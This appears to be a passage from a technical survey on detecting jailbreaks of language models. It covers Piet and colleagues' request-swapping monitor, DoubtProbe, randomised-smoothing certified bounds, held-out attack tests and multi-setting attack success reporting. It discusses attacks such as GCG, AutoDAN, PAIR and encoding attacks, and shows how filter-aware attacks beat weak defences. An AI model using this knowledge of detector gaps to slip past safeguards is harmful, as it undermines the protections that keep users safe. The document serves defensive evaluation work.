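Piet and colleagues added a monitor that does not rely on familiar wording. When a language model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the harmful request from the text around it and replaces that request with ten other harmful ones. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a universal jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts, several times as many as the retrained detector caught.

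The monitor acts only after an attack has worked, and its 1% false positive rate would cause too many false alarms. It is better suited to finding new attacks, which analysts could examine and then add to the detector's training data.

*DoubtProbe* checks whether a prompt can be rebuilt from a summary of it. One language model converts the prompt into a structured outline, another rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and a third compares the result with the original. Disguised requests tend to lose information in this process. A separate check looks for openly harmful requests. Together, the two checks cut the attack success rate from 29.3% to 10.0% on one set of jailbreaks and from 15.2% to 0.1% on attacks disguised as code. They flagged 1.6% to 2.2% of harmless prompts, which is also too many for a system that handles a lot of ordinary traffic.

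### Certified bounds

Only test results support the remedies above. A certified bound, by contrast, is a proof that no attack within a stated limit, even one nobody has thought of, can change the label the classifier assigns.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised smoothing to certify detectors of harmful prompts. This method makes many copies of a prompt, randomly hides or replaces some tokens in each, and averages the detector's outputs.

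A simplified version shows why this gives a guarantee. Suppose each copy hides every token with probability 0.9. If an attacker replaces $d$ tokens, a copy hides all of them with probability $0.9^d$, and the detector then receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. The average verdict can therefore change by at most

$$1 - 0.9^d$$

The same total variation argument applies to the random copies instead of a list of attacks. If the detector flags every copy of the original prompt and the threshold is 50%, replacing six tokens can't get the prompt through, because $0.9^6 = 0.53$, but replacing seven might, because $0.9^7 = 0.48$. Hiding more tokens extends the guarantee, but the detector then has to recognise a harmful request from even fewer words.

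The researchers use a tighter calculation, and in their main results they replace tokens at random instead of hiding them. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens per prompt. When the attacker could change only tokens in a fixed region at the end of the prompt, the guarantee for a detector based on Llama-3-8B covered an average of 6.41. Role-play stories and encodings change far more tokens than that, so these guarantees do not cover most of the attacks people use. Like a detection rate, a guarantee means little without a false positive rate.

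The true limit may be well above the certified one. In the same work, an attack with full knowledge of the system reduced most defences that make no random changes to 0% robustness, while defences that make random changes appeared 62% to 88% robust. The researchers consider those higher figures misleading, because randomness makes harmful prompts hard to find even when they exist. The true robustness of a defence that makes random changes lies between what its certificate proves and the robustness measured under the best known attack, and that range is currently wide.

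### Testing for attacks that nobody has listed

Developers can treat a known attack type as if it were new by removing the entire type and its close relatives from the training data, then measuring how well the classifier detects it. Leaving out one dataset at a time, as Fomin did, similarly tests detection on data from unfamiliar sources.

Such tests don't always show a large drop. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a set of 412 jailbreaks that use strategies absent from the training data and share little wording with it. F1, a score that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was only 2 to 3 points lower on this set than on the full test. The withheld strategies were fictional framing, role play with several roles, and added suffixes. These usually leave the request in readable English. A withheld encoding might have produced a much larger drop, as it did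 for Akhi's first detector.

The test attacks also need to target the whole system. When Chen, Wei and colleagues attacked a language model behind a filter for unnatural text, they succeeded 88% of the time when they took the filter into account in their search for attacks, and 8% of the time when they considered only the model. A developer who ran only the weaker test would have greatly overestimated how well the filter works.

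Finally, one attack can have many settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes that evaluators report the best setting, the mean over all settings, and the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. It also proposes a measure of how untypical the best result is:

$$\frac{\text{best} - \text{mean}}{\text{best}}$$

The table applies these measures to PAIR and to an attack that teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code.

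| Attack and target model | Settings | Best | Mean | At least one succeeds | (Best − mean) / best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.84 |

Under at least one setting, 43% of the requests succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, though the model looks fairly safe if one reports only the best setting. Someone testing a detector could likewise report the share of attacks it misses under at least one setting, at a fixed false positive rate.

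The mean and the union both depend on which settings the evaluator includes. Adding settings that never work lowers the mean, and adding any setting can raise the union but never lower it. Judging errors also accumulate across attempts. If the automated judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless answers harmful, and its errors are independent, 36 attempts on a request that never succeeds would produce at least one false success about 30% of the time. Evaluators should therefore state how many settings they tried and check by hand the requests where only one setting appeared to work.
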